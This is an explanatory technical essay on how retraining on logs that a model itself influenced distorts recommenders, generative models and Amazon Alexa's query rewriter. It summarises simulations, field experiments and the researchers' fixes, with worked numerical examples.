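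When its conditions hold, the theorem also guarantees only one stable model, but the jacket shop has two. Under the rule in case 1, retraining leaves both "always pale" and "always low weight" unchanged. The rule violates the theorem's conditions because a tiny change in the displays, around the 45% mark, switches the model from one reading to the other. Case 2 has the same two end points, but "always pale" is unstable there, since a single lightweight display is enough to start the growth. So if retraining no longer changes a model, that doesn't show that the model is right, or that it would have ended up the same from a different start.

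Large neural networks generally do not have strongly convex losses. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) works around part of this problem by defining how the data respond to the model's predictions instead of its parameters. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the data depend only on the model currently deployed, so a model deployed in January would get the same data if the company deployed it again in June. The bored viewer from the first section breaks this assumption, because the videos she has already watched affect how long she watches the next.

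### When interests or outputs run away

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, study what happens if each recommendation changes the user's interest in the item. They call the interest weakly degenerate if it keeps reaching new extremes, even if it sometimes comes back, and strongly degenerate if it drifts off and never returns. Their simplest model is

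next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

where k and b are constants. If k lies between −2 and 0, the interest settles at −b/k. If k is positive, any gap between the interest and that value grows exponentially, and if k is below −2, the interest swings back and forth ever more widely. The bored viewer's attention span follows this formula with k = −0.5 and b = 1, which is why it settled at 2. With k = 0.1 and b = 0, an interest of 1 would grow to 6.7 after 20 recommendations.

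Jiang and colleagues extend the analysis to interests that change partly at random. Weak degeneracy then requires little more than some chance of an interest rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of it falling when it is below. Even a random walk with no overall direction meets this condition, so weak degeneracy alone is not evidence that a recommender reinforces anything. Strong degeneracy requires that each change be limited in size and that interests that are already extreme keep becoming more extreme, on average, at some minimum rate.

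A recommender that knows a user's interests exactly and always shows the top items can push those interests to extremes faster than a less accurate one. Random recommendations also do this, though slowly, if the catalogue is fixed and the same items keep coming back. Jiang and colleagues recommend continuous exploration and a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time, so that the service can limit how often it shows any one item. Their model treats items as independent, considers one user at a time and puts no limit on interest. In practice, nobody can observe interest directly.

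The variety of what users are offered can also collapse while what they want stays fixed, as in case 2. The same can happen when a company trains an image or text generator on whichever of its outputs users picked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that if the company trains only on these outputs, the average reward (a score for how much users like an output) rises while its variance vanishes. Similarly, the jacket shop's sales rise towards 360 per 1,000 as its pale jackets disappear from view. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), the outputs also influence what users come to like. Even a slight initial preference for one item can then let that item take over, and the system has several possible end states.

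*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to selecting by a single reward, and proposes alternating between conflicting rewards. In the jacket shop, the engineers could train one round on purchases by people who meant "low weight" and the next on purchases by people who meant "pale". The odds would rise by a factor of 0.5/0.15 and then fall by the same factor, so neither reading would disappear. But the engineers would need to know what each customer meant, and the shop's log does not record that.

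### How far human labels and sampling can limit the drift

A company can also keep adding examples that people have labelled. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analyse a data set that gains m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model in every round. They track a chosen statistic, such as the share of photographs labelled "nurse". The calibration error δ is the most by which this statistic can differ, on average, between a model's training data and its outputs. They prove that, however many rounds follow, the model's outputs differ from the human labels by at most

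δ × (m + k)/m

The size of δ depends heavily on how the model chooses its answers. Suppose two-thirds of the women in a set of hospital photographs are nurses and the rest are doctors, but the pictures don't show which are which. A model that always picks the most likely label will call them all nurses, while one that samples, choosing "nurse" two-thirds of the time, will preserve the original proportions.

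In the jacket shop, a model trained on the true split that always picked the likelier reading would choose "low weight" for 100% of requests instead of 60%, so δ would be at least 40 percentage points. If people labelled one example in five, the bound would be at least 200 points, which is no limit because two percentages can't differ by more than 100 points. With the same labelling rate, a model that sampled its readings and had a δ of 2 points would stay within 10 points of the human labels, choosing "low weight" for between 50% and 70% of requests.

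Taori and Hashimoto tested the idea in three settings.

| Task and statistic | Share of new data labelled by the model | First model | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images, half of them dogs: share labelled "dog" | 80% | About 50% | 0.8 points higher after 90 rounds |
| Describing activities, 70% of them by women: share labelled "female" | 80% | 90% | 97% after 16 rounds |
| Completing text by sampling: quotation marks per text | 80% | 0.4 | 0.6 after 13 rounds |
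| Completing text by searching for the likeliest wording: quotation marks per text | 80% | 2.5 | 5.7 after 13 rounds |

The dog classifier did not sample explicitly, but classifiers that fit their training data very closely can still reproduce the proportions in that data. The dog classifier's accuracy improved while its bias grew, because it had more data. In the second task, having people label half of the new examples made little difference, and the share still reached 95%. The first model's error was too large for the bound to rule anything out.

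The value in the last row exceeded the predicted bound. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model alone, which can make it too low, so a bound calculated this way is not a guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the distribution of requests and human labels stays the same over time, and that δ does not grow as the data set grows.

For purchase logs, a more important assumption in this analysis is that the model's labels enter the data whatever users do next. The shop in case 2 keeps a reading only if the customer buys. Its assistant samples in exact proportion to its training data, so δ is zero, yet "low weight" still climbs to 99%. Sampling prevents the model from exaggerating what is in the log, but it does not undo the selection that purchases introduce. Taori and Hashimoto leave this kind of selection to future work.

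Human labels do help in case 2. Suppose the engineers make up 20% of each round's training data from requests whose meaning customers have confirmed, split 60 to 40, and take the other 80% from purchases. The next share of "low weight" is then

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.36s / (0.36s + 0.29(1 − s))

and it settles at 75% instead of climbing towards 100%. If confirmed requests make up half of the data, it settles at 65%. The remaining five points come from the purchases, which still favour the reading that sells better.

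## Judging how strong the loop is in recommender systems

The calculations in the last section need figures that a shop rarely has, such as how often customers buy a jacket only because it is on the page. Some researchers look for the loop's effects by simulating users, letting a recommender choose what those users see, and retraining it on their choices. Others experiment on working services, where the customers are real but the company controls the data and trials tend to be short. Both groups mostly measure variety, popularity or engagement. None of the studies below tested whether a system had correctly inferred what its users meant.

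### Measures of variety and similarity

Studies often use two measures, the Gini coefficient and the Jaccard index. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly purchases are spread over items. It is 0 when every item sells equally well and close to 1 when a few items take nearly all the sales. Researchers calculate it for a whole shop (collective diversity) and for each customer (individual diversity), and in both cases a higher Gini means less diversity. The Jaccard index measures how similar two customers' purchases are. It divides the number of items both have bought by the number at least one of them has bought, so two customers with ten items each and four in common score 4/16, or 0.25.

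In the retail simulations below, the individual Gini covers only things the customer has already bought, so it measures how evenly she spreads her purchases, not how many different things she tries. Someone who buys coffee five times and tea five times scores 0, the most diverse score possible, while someone who buys coffee ten times and nine other things once each scores 0.43. The score can also change as a purchase history gets longer, even if the customer's habits stay the same. A customer who buys coffee four times and one new thing every month scores 0.30 after the first month and 0.72 after a year.

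### Four simulations with retraining

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) used an invented population whose tastes were known exactly. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) started from real film ratings, and *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) from real Amazon purchases. Four months later, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with a changed set-up and added music-listening records.

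| | Chaney and colleagues | Mansoury and colleagues | Barlacchi and colleagues, 2025 | Barlacchi and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 100 invented users, ten new items per step | 6,040 users, 3,706 films, about 1 million ratings | 2,191 Amazon customers, 1,561 product categories | 1,021 Amazon customers, 1,448 items; 366 Last.fm listeners, 9,254 artists |
| How users choose | By own taste and position in the list | They accept recommended films, mostly from the top | They follow recommendations with a set probability | As in 2025 |
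| Retraining | Once, after 50 of 100 steps, or at each of the last 90 steps | Every round for 20 rounds | Monthly for two years, on the latest four months | Monthly for two years, on all data at first, later on the last twelve months plus the starting data |
| Algorithms | Six, including a random and an ideal one | Three | Seven | Eight |

The rules for how users choose matter more than the sizes of the data sets. Each of Chaney and colleagues' users takes exactly one item per step, the one with the highest value of

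worth to her × n^(−0.8)

where n is the item's position in the list. The second item has to be worth 1.7 times as much to her as the first before she will take it, and the tenth 6.3 times as much. These users know about 98% of what an item is worth to them, so the recommender influences them mainly through the order of the list. Chaney and colleagues tried other versions of the formula and found the same results.

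Mansoury and colleagues add each accepted film to the user's profile with an estimated rating. The estimate combines the user's rating habits, the film's average rating and random noise, but doesn't account for whether this user would like this particular film. Taken literally, the formula also gives most accepted films the maximum rating. If a user's ratings average 3.6 with a standard deviation of 1, and a film averages 3.5, the formula gives 3.6 + 1 × 3.5 = 7.1 before noise, and the simulation caps this at 5.

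In both retail simulations, a shopper takes one of 20 recommended items with a probability called the adoption rate. Otherwise she chooses for herself from a set of current best-sellers (40%), her own usual purchases (40%) and things she has never bought (20%). Her choice within that set depends on how popular each item is, how concentrated her past purchases are, and chance. The researchers copy her shopping days and the number of items she buys from the real data.

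### How far retraining makes users alike

A good recommender should produce some convergence, since two people who love crime novels ought to find the same ones. Chaney and colleagues knew every user's tastes, so they could compare each algorithm with an ideal recommender and count only the convergence beyond what the ideal produced. They paired each user with the user the algorithm rated most similar and calculated the Jaccard index for each pair.

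When the algorithms were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender and then drifted back. When the algorithms were retrained at every step, all except the random one made users more alike than their tastes justified. This excess similarity kept growing with the number of cycles, and users didn't get better items. Among randomly chosen pairs of users, the effect was strongest for a recommender that shows everyone the most popular items and weakest for one that matches item attributes to users' interests.

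The harm also varied between users. Those who got less value from the items they chose had generally become more like their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that a model with a compact description of taste fits unusual users badly, and that these users then drift towards choices that suit somebody else.

In retail simulations, the same tendency depends heavily on the algorithm. In the 2025 simulation, raising the adoption rate from 0 to 1 increased average similarity between customers by up to 110% with LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between customers and items. With NeuMF, a neural network that was the most accurate of the seven algorithms, similarity fell by up to 33%.

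Picking a "safe" algorithm from such a list would be unwise, because an algorithm's effect can differ widely between simulations. Two other methods, BPR and SpectralCF, made customers moderately more alike in 2025 but more than doubled similarity in the 2026 simulation on purchases from the same Amazon collection. The 2026 simulation used different rules for including customers, a different training window and some different algorithm settings. On the Last.fm data, where listeners have far more artists to choose from, no algorithm raised similarity by more than about 15%.

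Mansoury and colleagues looked at two groups, men and women, instead of pairs. Women make up 28% of the users in their film data and gave 25% of the ratings. The researchers described each person's recorded taste as a distribution over 18 genres and tracked changes using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Over 20 rounds, the profiles of men and women grew more alike. Women's profiles moved further from their starting point than men's did, towards the average of the original data, which came mostly from men.

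Mansoury and colleagues point out that only the records changed, not anyone's actual taste. When a simulated woman accepts a war film, the simulation adds it to her profile, whatever a real woman would have thought of it. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about how viewers behave, but it is a clear illustration of feedback contamination, because the profiles a model learns from show changing tastes even though the people stay the same.

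### Concentration on fewer items

Popular items can gain at the expense of others even if customers do not become more alike in other respects. Chaney and colleagues found that matrix factorization, which describes users and items by short lists of numbers, made users about as similar as attribute matching did, but spread their choices more unequally across items. A team that tracks only user similarity or only inequality among items can miss a change in the other.

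Mansoury and colleagues give a formula for how fast popularity builds up. Suppose the log holds D records, users add K more in a round, and the recommended items are on average θ more popular than those already in the log. The average popularity in the log then rises by

K × θ / (D + K)

If a log of a million records gains 50,000 new ones, and the recommended films have 100 more ratings than average, the average rises by about 4.8 ratings per round. The next model starts from this higher average. The formula assumes that recommendations are always more popular than the log, so it describes how the bias spreads but doesn't prove that every recommender has it. All three algorithms tested did show the pattern. BPR at first recommended a relatively large part of the catalogue, but its recommendations then narrowed the most clearly.

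In the 2025 retail simulation, collective diversity fell by up to 28%, again with LightGCN. LightGCN recommended only the 20 best-selling categories, and at full adoption, when customers followed every recommendation, sales of all other categories stayed at their starting level. With NeuMF, collective diversity fell at intermediate adoption rates but was near its starting level at full adoption.

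The 2026 simulation produced a larger shift. With SpectralCF on the Amazon data, the collective Gini was 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. In one example, coffee sold 36% more and electrical outlets sold 86% less at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2.

Much of this could have been predicted from coverage, the share of the catalogue that an algorithm recommends. Barlacchi and colleagues report each algorithm's coverage in its initial test, before the simulated loop began. On the Amazon data, SpectralCF covered 1.7% of the items, DCN-V2 (a neural network that also uses customer and product details) 4.1%, and BPR 7.5%. The other five algorithms each covered about 39% or more. The three with the lowest coverage went on to concentrate sales and homogenise customers most. On Last.fm, SpectralCF covered 57% of the artists, and the spread of listeners over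 artists hardly changed. Eight algorithms on two data sets are too few to establish a rule, but an engineer can measure coverage from a day's recommendations, and customers have little chance to correct a model that starts by recommending only 2% of the catalogue.

### Whether individual baskets get broader

In the 2025 simulation, the average individual Gini also fell as the adoption rate rose from 0 to 1, by 11% with LightGCN and by 35% with NeuMF. Barlacchi and colleagues describe this as an increase in individual diversity, but nearly all of the change came from medium and heavy buyers. The Gini barely changed for the tenth of customers who bought least.

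Barlacchi and colleagues revised this conclusion in their 2026 paper. The 2025 result came from comparing shoppers who follow recommendations with shoppers who don't, at the end of two years. When they held the adoption rate fixed and followed the same shoppers month by month, individual diversity fell steadily with every algorithm on both data sets. They call the broadening illusory.

We can't learn much from either result about the effect of retraining alone. The decline over time was similar at every adoption rate, including zero, where nobody follows the recommender. Even these shoppers choose partly among best-sellers and their own past favourites, which creates a feedback loop without the recommender. And if the researchers calculated the Gini over each shopper's whole history, as their definition suggests, it would tend to rise for the same reason as the coffee buyer's above.

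The broadening in the 2025 simulation has a similar weakness. A simulated shopper who ignores recommendations takes two-fifths of her options from her own usual purchases, so almost any list of 20 other items will make her basket more even. The size of the effect depends on how repetitive the researchers assumed her to be. On the 2026 Amazon data, several algorithms made baskets slightly less even at intermediate adoption rates, and baskets became more even only when shoppers followed nearly every recommendation. On Last.fm, baskets became more even, but for SpectralCF the researchers attribute this to people dividing their time differently among artists they already knew.

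### What experiments on running services found

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed a randomised experiment at a large North American retailer, with 82,290 products and 1,138,238 users. Some customers saw "people who bought this also bought" recommendations, some saw a version based on product views instead of purchases, and some saw none. Both versions reduced the overall diversity of sales, and the purchase-based version reduced it more.

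Individual customers did not necessarily buy a narrower range. Recommendations helped them explore new kinds of products, but similar customers explored the same ones, so the extra variety did not show up in total sales. Niche products sold more than before but lost market share. For example, if sales of a popular printer rise from 1,000 to 1,300 and sales of an obscure one rise from 10 to 12, the obscure printer's sales have grown by 20%, but its share of their combined sales has fallen from 0.99% to 0.91%.

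Because the retailer in this experiment chose at random which customers saw recommendations, the two groups wanted the same things on average, yet their purchase records differed. An engineer who took each group's log as a record of what customers want would draw different conclusions about the same population. The experiment didn't compare successive models, so it can't show whether the gap widens with each retraining.

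Other kinds of recommender can have different effects. In their review of earlier work, Lee and Hosanagar cite evidence from *Will the Global Village Fracture into Tribes?*, by Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues, that recommendations based on product attributes increase both the overall diversity of sales and the overlap between customers. This evidence comes from existing records, not an experiment. Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues also found that consumers who buy the same amount choose a more similar mix of products after recommendations. So sales can become more diverse overall while customers become more alike.

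A recommender can also affect choices that look independent of it. Holtz's *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* describes a large experiment on Spotify, the music and podcast service, in which people changed what they streamed from parts of the app that the experiment had not altered. Recommendations may therefore have already influenced the searches or saved playlists that a team treats as an uncontaminated sample of what its users want.

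Facebook tested what happens when a recommender acts less on what it has inferred about users. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) start from a mathematical model in which users grow to like the things the system already predicts they like. When the system predicts a 73% chance that a moderately impressionable user will like a video, the actual chance in this model is about 85%. The system then raises its prediction, but the actual chance remains higher. They prove that such a system's estimate of a user's preferences never stabilizes, which follows largely from the assumption that predictions strengthen preferences.

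The researchers chose Facebook users for whom more than 25% of recommended videos over a week had contained borderline nudity, which broke no rules. For 37,000 of these users, they multiplied the ranking scores of such videos by 0.1, and they left the feeds of another 37,000 unchanged. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively fewer borderline videos than the second. The first group's overall interaction with content, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%.

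The experiment tests a remedy and does not measure how the original exposure built up. But it gives a reason to doubt that the heavy exposure to borderline videos in the log reflected a strong wish for them. If it had, removing most of those videos should have made the feed less engaging. The system may have overestimated users' interest, or users may have liked the videos but liked their replacements a little more. Likes and comments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

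### Why an ordinary A/B test can miss the loop

Pinterest, a service for saving and sharing images, encountered the loop while introducing a new ranking model for its home feed that uses up to 100 of a person's most recent actions. An A/B test gave the new model to a randomly chosen 1.5% of visitors to the feed and a version without those actions as input to another 1.5%. With the new model, people saved 11% more images and hid 10% fewer.

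When Pinterest's engineers did not retrain the new model, its advantage shrank over two weeks, so they now retrain it twice a week. When Pinterest gave the model to everyone, it improved the feed more than it had in the test. The engineers attribute this to a feedback loop. People who get a more responsive feed save more. Their actions change the information the model has about them and become training data for the next version.

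The company did not publish the size of the extra gain, and there was no control group once everyone had the model, so a change of season could have contributed. The model may also learn better from sessions it ranked itself because the data match its own rankings, even if nobody's behaviour changed. The result is still notable because the loop appears to have helped the company's own measure of success. The new model also showed each user 2 to 3% fewer broad topics. The engineers reduced this drop to 1% by hiding some recent actions from the model during training.

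A loop could go undetected because of how the test is designed. If all versions of a model learn from one shared log, a version that serves 1.5% of users contributes at most about 15 of every 1,000 training records, and the rest come from sessions that other versions ranked. The test therefore measures the new model with almost none of its own influence on the data, and full deployment raises that influence from 1.5% to 100%. The test could miss harmful effects of the loop as easily as helpful ones.

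A team can measure the difference by running three groups for several rounds of retraining:

1. The old model, trained on its own group's log.
2. The new model, trained on an equally large sample of the old model's log.
3. The new model, trained only on its own group's log.

The difference between groups 1 and 2 shows what the new model contributes, and the difference between groups 2 and 3 shows what its own data add. The groups need to be large, because each model learns from only part of the traffic. They also aren't fully separate in a shop where all customers see the same reviews and compete for the same stock.

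### Where simulations and experiments disagree

In the simulation with LightGCN at full adoption, products outside the top 20 gained no sales, whereas niche products in Lee and Hosanagar's experiment gained sales, though their market share fell. Part of this difference arises because Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation fixes the number of things each customer buys, so every extra sale of one product replaces a sale of another. In a real shop, recommendations can also lead people to buy more in total.

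Simulated users also follow recommendations very closely. Chaney and colleagues' users take an item at every step, and Mansoury and colleagues' users can only choose films from the recommendation list. The strongest retail results come from an adoption rate of 1. Real rates are hard to measure. Lee and Hosanagar cite figures from 2008 in which nearly 35% of sales at Amazon and 60% of choices on Netflix originate from recommendations. But such figures include purchases that customers would have made anyway, and they omit the kind of spillover that Holtz observed on Spotify. For a shop, results at adoption rates between 0.2 and 0.5 therefore seem more relevant than those at 1.

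The simulations also leave out outside influences. Real customers respond to prices, advertisements, friends and the weather, so the log includes choices that the recommender did not cause. Barlacchi and colleagues name price sensitivity, brand loyalty and the search for novelty as gaps in their simulation. Without these influences, a simulated loop will probably look stronger and more regular than a real one. But some outside influences would push in the same direction as the recommender, such as an advertising campaign for products that already sell well.

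Experiments can err in the other direction because they are short. Their length is better measured in retrainings than in weeks. A three-week trial covers about six retrainings at Pinterest's pace and possibly none at a shop that retrains monthly. In case 2 of the jacket example, the share of "low weight" rises from 50% to 79% over six rounds, but a trial that ends before the first retraining would find no change. Barlacchi and colleagues have not yet tested how the frequency of retraining affects their results.

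Access to data limits both kinds of work. Companies decide which experiments happen on their services and what they publish about them, so outside researchers rely on a few public datasets. As far as Barlacchi and colleagues know, the Amazon and Last.fm datasets are the only large public ones that track people's actual consumption over a long period. Such datasets can also reflect the influence of earlier recommenders. Amazon's customers saw its recommendations while they shopped, so even a simulation with an adoption rate of zero starts from habits that a recommender helped to form.

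Chaney and colleagues argue that the same problem affects accuracy tests on old logs. In the first section's printer example, the log holds few clicks on printer B because the shop rarely showed it, so a new model that recommends B would get little credit in such a test. A model that resembles the old recommender will score well. The MovieLens website, which supplied Mansoury and colleagues' film ratings, suggests films by collaborative filtering, so other collaborative filters will probably look good on its data. Chaney and colleagues did not measure this advantage, but in a preliminary trial they found that giving records different weights, a method covered in a later section, could reduce the excess similarity between users and raise the value users got.

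### Inferring misreadings from a loss of variety

The variety of a recommender's output doesn't show whether it has interpreted users correctly. If nearly every household in a town buys one brand of coffee because they like it best, sales are concentrated even though the shop has understood its customers. Now suppose the jacket shop showed pale jackets to the customers who meant "low weight" and lightweight jackets to those who meant "pale". The shop would display both kinds often, so the diversity figures would look healthy, but every customer would see the wrong jackets.

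Engagement is no more reliable a measure of the loop's strength, because it can rise whether the loop gets stronger or weaker. Saves went up at Pinterest when the loop reinforced the model's choices, and interaction went up at Facebook when researchers restrained those choices.

Lee and Hosanagar's experiment shows that a recommender changes purchase records while customers' wishes stay the same on average. Under that condition, a misreading of what they want can enter the training data unnoticed. Of these studies, Chaney and colleagues' simulation comes closest to measuring the harm, because it compares users' choices with their true tastes. There, the excess similarity built up only under repeated retraining and was greatest among users who were getting the least from the service. But the simulated users never type a request that the recommender could misunderstand, so it can only misjudge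 their tastes.

A search engine or an assistant also has the user's own words, which should limit how far a loop can move the system away from what people mean by a clear request such as "black ink cartridge". The words help much less with an ambiguous request such as "light jacket". If a team finds that its sales or answers have become less varied after several retrainings, it could therefore start by asking a sample of customers who made ambiguous requests what they had wanted. The sample should overrepresent customers with unusual tastes, because their results can get worse while the average over all users improves.

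## A voice assistant that learned from its own rewrites

In 2019, Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, was using a system that silently rewrote users' requests before acting on them, changing those it was likely to get wrong into ones it could handle. The system learned these rewrites from the log of earlier requests, and the rewrites then altered what went into the log. Amazon's researchers later explained how this damaged the system and published a fix. This is probably the most direct documented case of a model changing the intent records it learns from.

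### How the original system learned

Alexa first turns speech into text. A second component interprets the text, so that "play despicable me" becomes a request for music with "despicable me" as the album name. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2020) describes a rewriter that sits between these two steps. It looks up the text in a database and, for example, replaces "play babe shark" with "play baby shark". Alexa does not ask the customer to confirm the change, because the researchers considered the question itself a nuisance.

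The rewrites came from customers who had corrected Alexa themselves. When Alexa hears "play maj and dragons" and finds nothing, some people give up, but others repeat the request more clearly and get Imagine Dragons. To find such corrections, the researchers took three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and divided them into sessions. A session is a series of requests from one customer to one device, with no more than 45 seconds between consecutive requests.

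A session counted as a failure if the customer gave up after Alexa could not fulfil the request, or cut Alexa off with a command such as "stop". All other sessions counted as successes, including any in which the customer let the wrong song play.

The researchers combined the sessions into an absorbing Markov chain. This is a model of movement between states in which the next step depends only on the current state, and in which some states are final. Here the ordinary states were about a million interpretations of requests, and the two final states were success and failure. The probability of moving from one interpretation to another was the share of times customers had done so in the log. For a request s and a possible replacement t, the model calculates

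score of t = P(success immediately after t) × expected number of visits to t in a session starting at s

The score for a request t is the probability that a session starting with request s ends in success at t. If another request scores higher than s itself, the system rewrites s as the request with the highest score. Otherwise it leaves s unchanged.

The paper illustrates this with three sessions in which people try to play the album *Despicable Me*. One misunderstood request appears four times. Customers repeat it once, give up once, and twice try a different wording that leads to "play despicable me" and success. The repeat isn't counted because it only postpones the outcome. Two of the other three attempts end in success, so "play despicable me" scores 2/3. The misunderstood request never succeeded, so it scores 0. The real system required more customers and sessions before it relied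 on such a pattern.

Amazon recalculated the rewrites every day. A filter then compared how often exchanges went wrong with and without each rewrite, and blocked rewrites that did significantly worse than the original request. *Feedback-based self-learning in large-scale conversational AI agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the same paper, reports that the filter ran every four hours. A neural network trained on a fairly small set of annotated examples flagged the exchanges that had gone wrong.

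### What the first tests showed

In an A/B test lasting more than two weeks, rewriting reduced the rate of defective exchanges by over 30%. Three months after the launch, 11.8 rewrites had significantly improved customers' experience for every one that had significantly worsened it, so about 92% of the rewrites with a clear effect helped. This win/loss ratio counts each distinct rewrite once, however often Alexa used it.

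Annotators had also checked 5,679 rewrites by hand and judged 93.4% of them accurate. One inaccurate rewrite changed "play carter five by lil wayne" to "play carter four by lil wayne". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that the first request had often failed for a time, so people asked for something similar instead. The model wrongly learned to treat the substitute as a synonym, as in the oat milk example.

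### Two ways to misattribute the outcome

These tests did not examine how the rewrites affected later training data. Once a rewrite is live, a session contains both the customer's request and the rewritten one Alexa acted on, and the training method has to attribute the outcome to one of them. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) shows that always choosing the customer's request leads to errors, and so does always choosing the rewrite.

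The first rule leaves the rewrite out of the training data. The paper's example is "play theme", a common mishearing of "play team". Customers rephrase until they get the song by Lorde, so the first model learns to change "play theme" to "play team by lorde". The right song now plays at once, but the data show only "play theme" followed by success. The next model therefore learns to leave "play theme" unchanged. With invented figures, the data for every 100 requests would look like this:

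| State of the rewrite | Success credited to "play theme" | Success after rephrasing to "play team by lorde" | Failure | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet in use | 20 | 60 | 20 | Start rewriting |
| In use, but missing from the data | 90 | 5 | 5 | Stop rewriting |
| Dropped | 20 | 60 | 20 | Start rewriting again |

The switch takes time because the model learns from about 90 days of records. With these figures and steady traffic, the rewrite would run for about 29 days, disappear for about 61, and then return. The model drops a rewrite sooner if it works better.

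Under the second rule, the data always include the rewrite as a step in what the customer was asking for. Suppose "play la da dee" works well, but Alexa changes it to "play lady". The data would then record customers as moving from the first request to the second. None of these sessions could end in success at "play la da dee", because Alexa never acted on it. Like the shop that showed only pale jackets, Alexa would stop collecting evidence about the option it had abandoned. The original request would look more and more defective, and training would push the model to keep rewriting it.

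Customers can still get the right song by rephrasing the request, for example as "play la da dee by cody simpson". But the model adapts slowly to such corrections and may never recover. Anyone who lets the wrong song play adds another apparent success for "play lady". The filter could block the rewrite, but it works on the finished list and does not correct the data behind it.

Ponnusamy and colleagues explain both errors through examples and do not report how many of Alexa's rewrites they affected.

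### Keeping the request and the rewrite apart

The researchers' fix, which they call a self-aware model, represents the customer's request and Alexa's rewrite as separate states. It then sets how far to include each rewrite. If Alexa rewrote a request and another request followed, the model weights three links.

| Link | Weight |
|---|---|
| From the request to the rewrite | α = P(success rate with the rewrite > success rate without it) |
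| From the rewrite to the customer's next request | β = α^ρ |
| From the original request straight to the next one | γ = 1 − αβ |

The most important weight is α, the probability that a request succeeds more often with the rewrite than without it. To calculate α, the model compares sessions in which Alexa used the rewrite with sessions in which it left the same request unchanged. It describes each success rate by a beta distribution, which shows how plausible each possible rate is given the records so far. Suppose the request succeeds in three of five sessions without the rewrite and in four of five with it. If all rates were equally plausible beforehand, α is about 0.73. With 60 of 100 and 80 of 100, the success rates are the same, but α exceeds 0.99 because of the additional evidence.

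The exponent ρ measures how closely the customer's next request resembles the rewrite in spelling and sound, on a scale from 0 to 1. A close resemblance suggests the customer is still trying to get the same thing, so it lowers β. For example, if ρ is 0.8 and α is 0.9, then γ is 0.17 and the model mostly follows the path through the rewrite. If α is 0.1, then γ is 0.98 and the model gives the rewrite almost no weight.

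In the two examples, the good rewrite for "play theme" therefore stays in the data, and its successes count in its favor. The bad rewrite for "play la da dee" has little weight, so its failures no longer count against the original request.

The method needs recent sessions in which Alexa did not use the rewrite. Once Alexa rewrites every "play theme" request, a 90-day log will eventually contain no such sessions. When there is too little data on one customer, the system uses results from all customers. If there is still too little, it uses results for similar rewrites, such as those that add an artist's name. Taken literally, the published formula for this last step depends only on how far α is from 0.5, so a type of rewrite that nearly always hurts would get the same weight as one that nearly always helps.

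The comparison is also not randomised. If Alexa mostly left a request alone before a song came out and rewrote it afterwards, the song's release could explain the higher success rate. Leaving a small random share of requests unchanged would address both problems, but it would let through some errors that rewriting would have prevented.

### Results of the repair

The researchers tested the new model on requests with labelled good and bad rewrites. They also tested a separate improvement, condensing a conversation of several turns into one synthetic request. If Alexa has to ask which playlist to add a song to, for example, the exchange becomes a single complete request in the training data.

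The first test was whether the model could tell which requests needed a rewrite. Precision is the share of the requests it selected that needed a rewrite, and recall is the share of the requests needing a rewrite that it selected. F1 combines the two, and all three range from 0 to 1.

| Change to the original model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic requests only | +0.10 | +0.17 | +0.26 |
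| Self-aware weights only | +0.18 | +0.47 | +0.55 |
| Both | +0.17 | +0.51 | +0.58 |

Most of the gain came from the self-aware weights. The paper doesn't give the original model's scores, but its F1 was at most 0.42, because F1 can't exceed 1 and it rose by 0.58. So the model Amazon had been using was poor at deciding when to intervene on this test set.

The second test measured how well the model chose good rewrites. It used PR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold for accepting a rewrite changes. The self-aware model's PR-AUC was 27.45% higher than the original model's when both had the synthetic requests.

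The results over time are the most relevant to the feedback loop. The researchers retrained both models on new customer feedback and tracked their F1 scores on the second task. The self-aware model's score rose from its starting point, while the original model's fell. The self-aware model also changed its preferred rewrites more often over 30 days. Together with the rising score, this suggests that the model was adapting. The changes alone would be weak evidence, because an oscillating system also changes its rewrites.

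Amazon then deployed the new model in six languages and retrained it daily. After nearly six weeks of A/B testing, customers had 22.73% (German) to 31.22% (French) fewer defective exchanges than with the original model. In English, the reduction was 25.78%. The new model took about 8% more computation to train.

These percentages are relative to the older rewriter, whereas the 30% reduction in the first paper was relative to no rewriting. Neither paper gives the underlying defect rate, so a reader can't tell whether a 25% cut means one fewer error in 20 requests or one in 2,000. Outside researchers can't repeat the tests because the logs belong to Amazon. The 2022 paper also doesn't state whether the two models in the A/B test learned from a shared log, and sharing one could have hidden part of the difference between them.

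Another weakness is that the method and its test both rely on the same model, which scores the quality of each exchange. The success rates behind α come from those scores, and the model also helped to label the test set, although people checked the labels. If it scores resignation as satisfaction, the repair will favour rewrites that customers merely tolerate. Ponnusamy and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits the model's errors.

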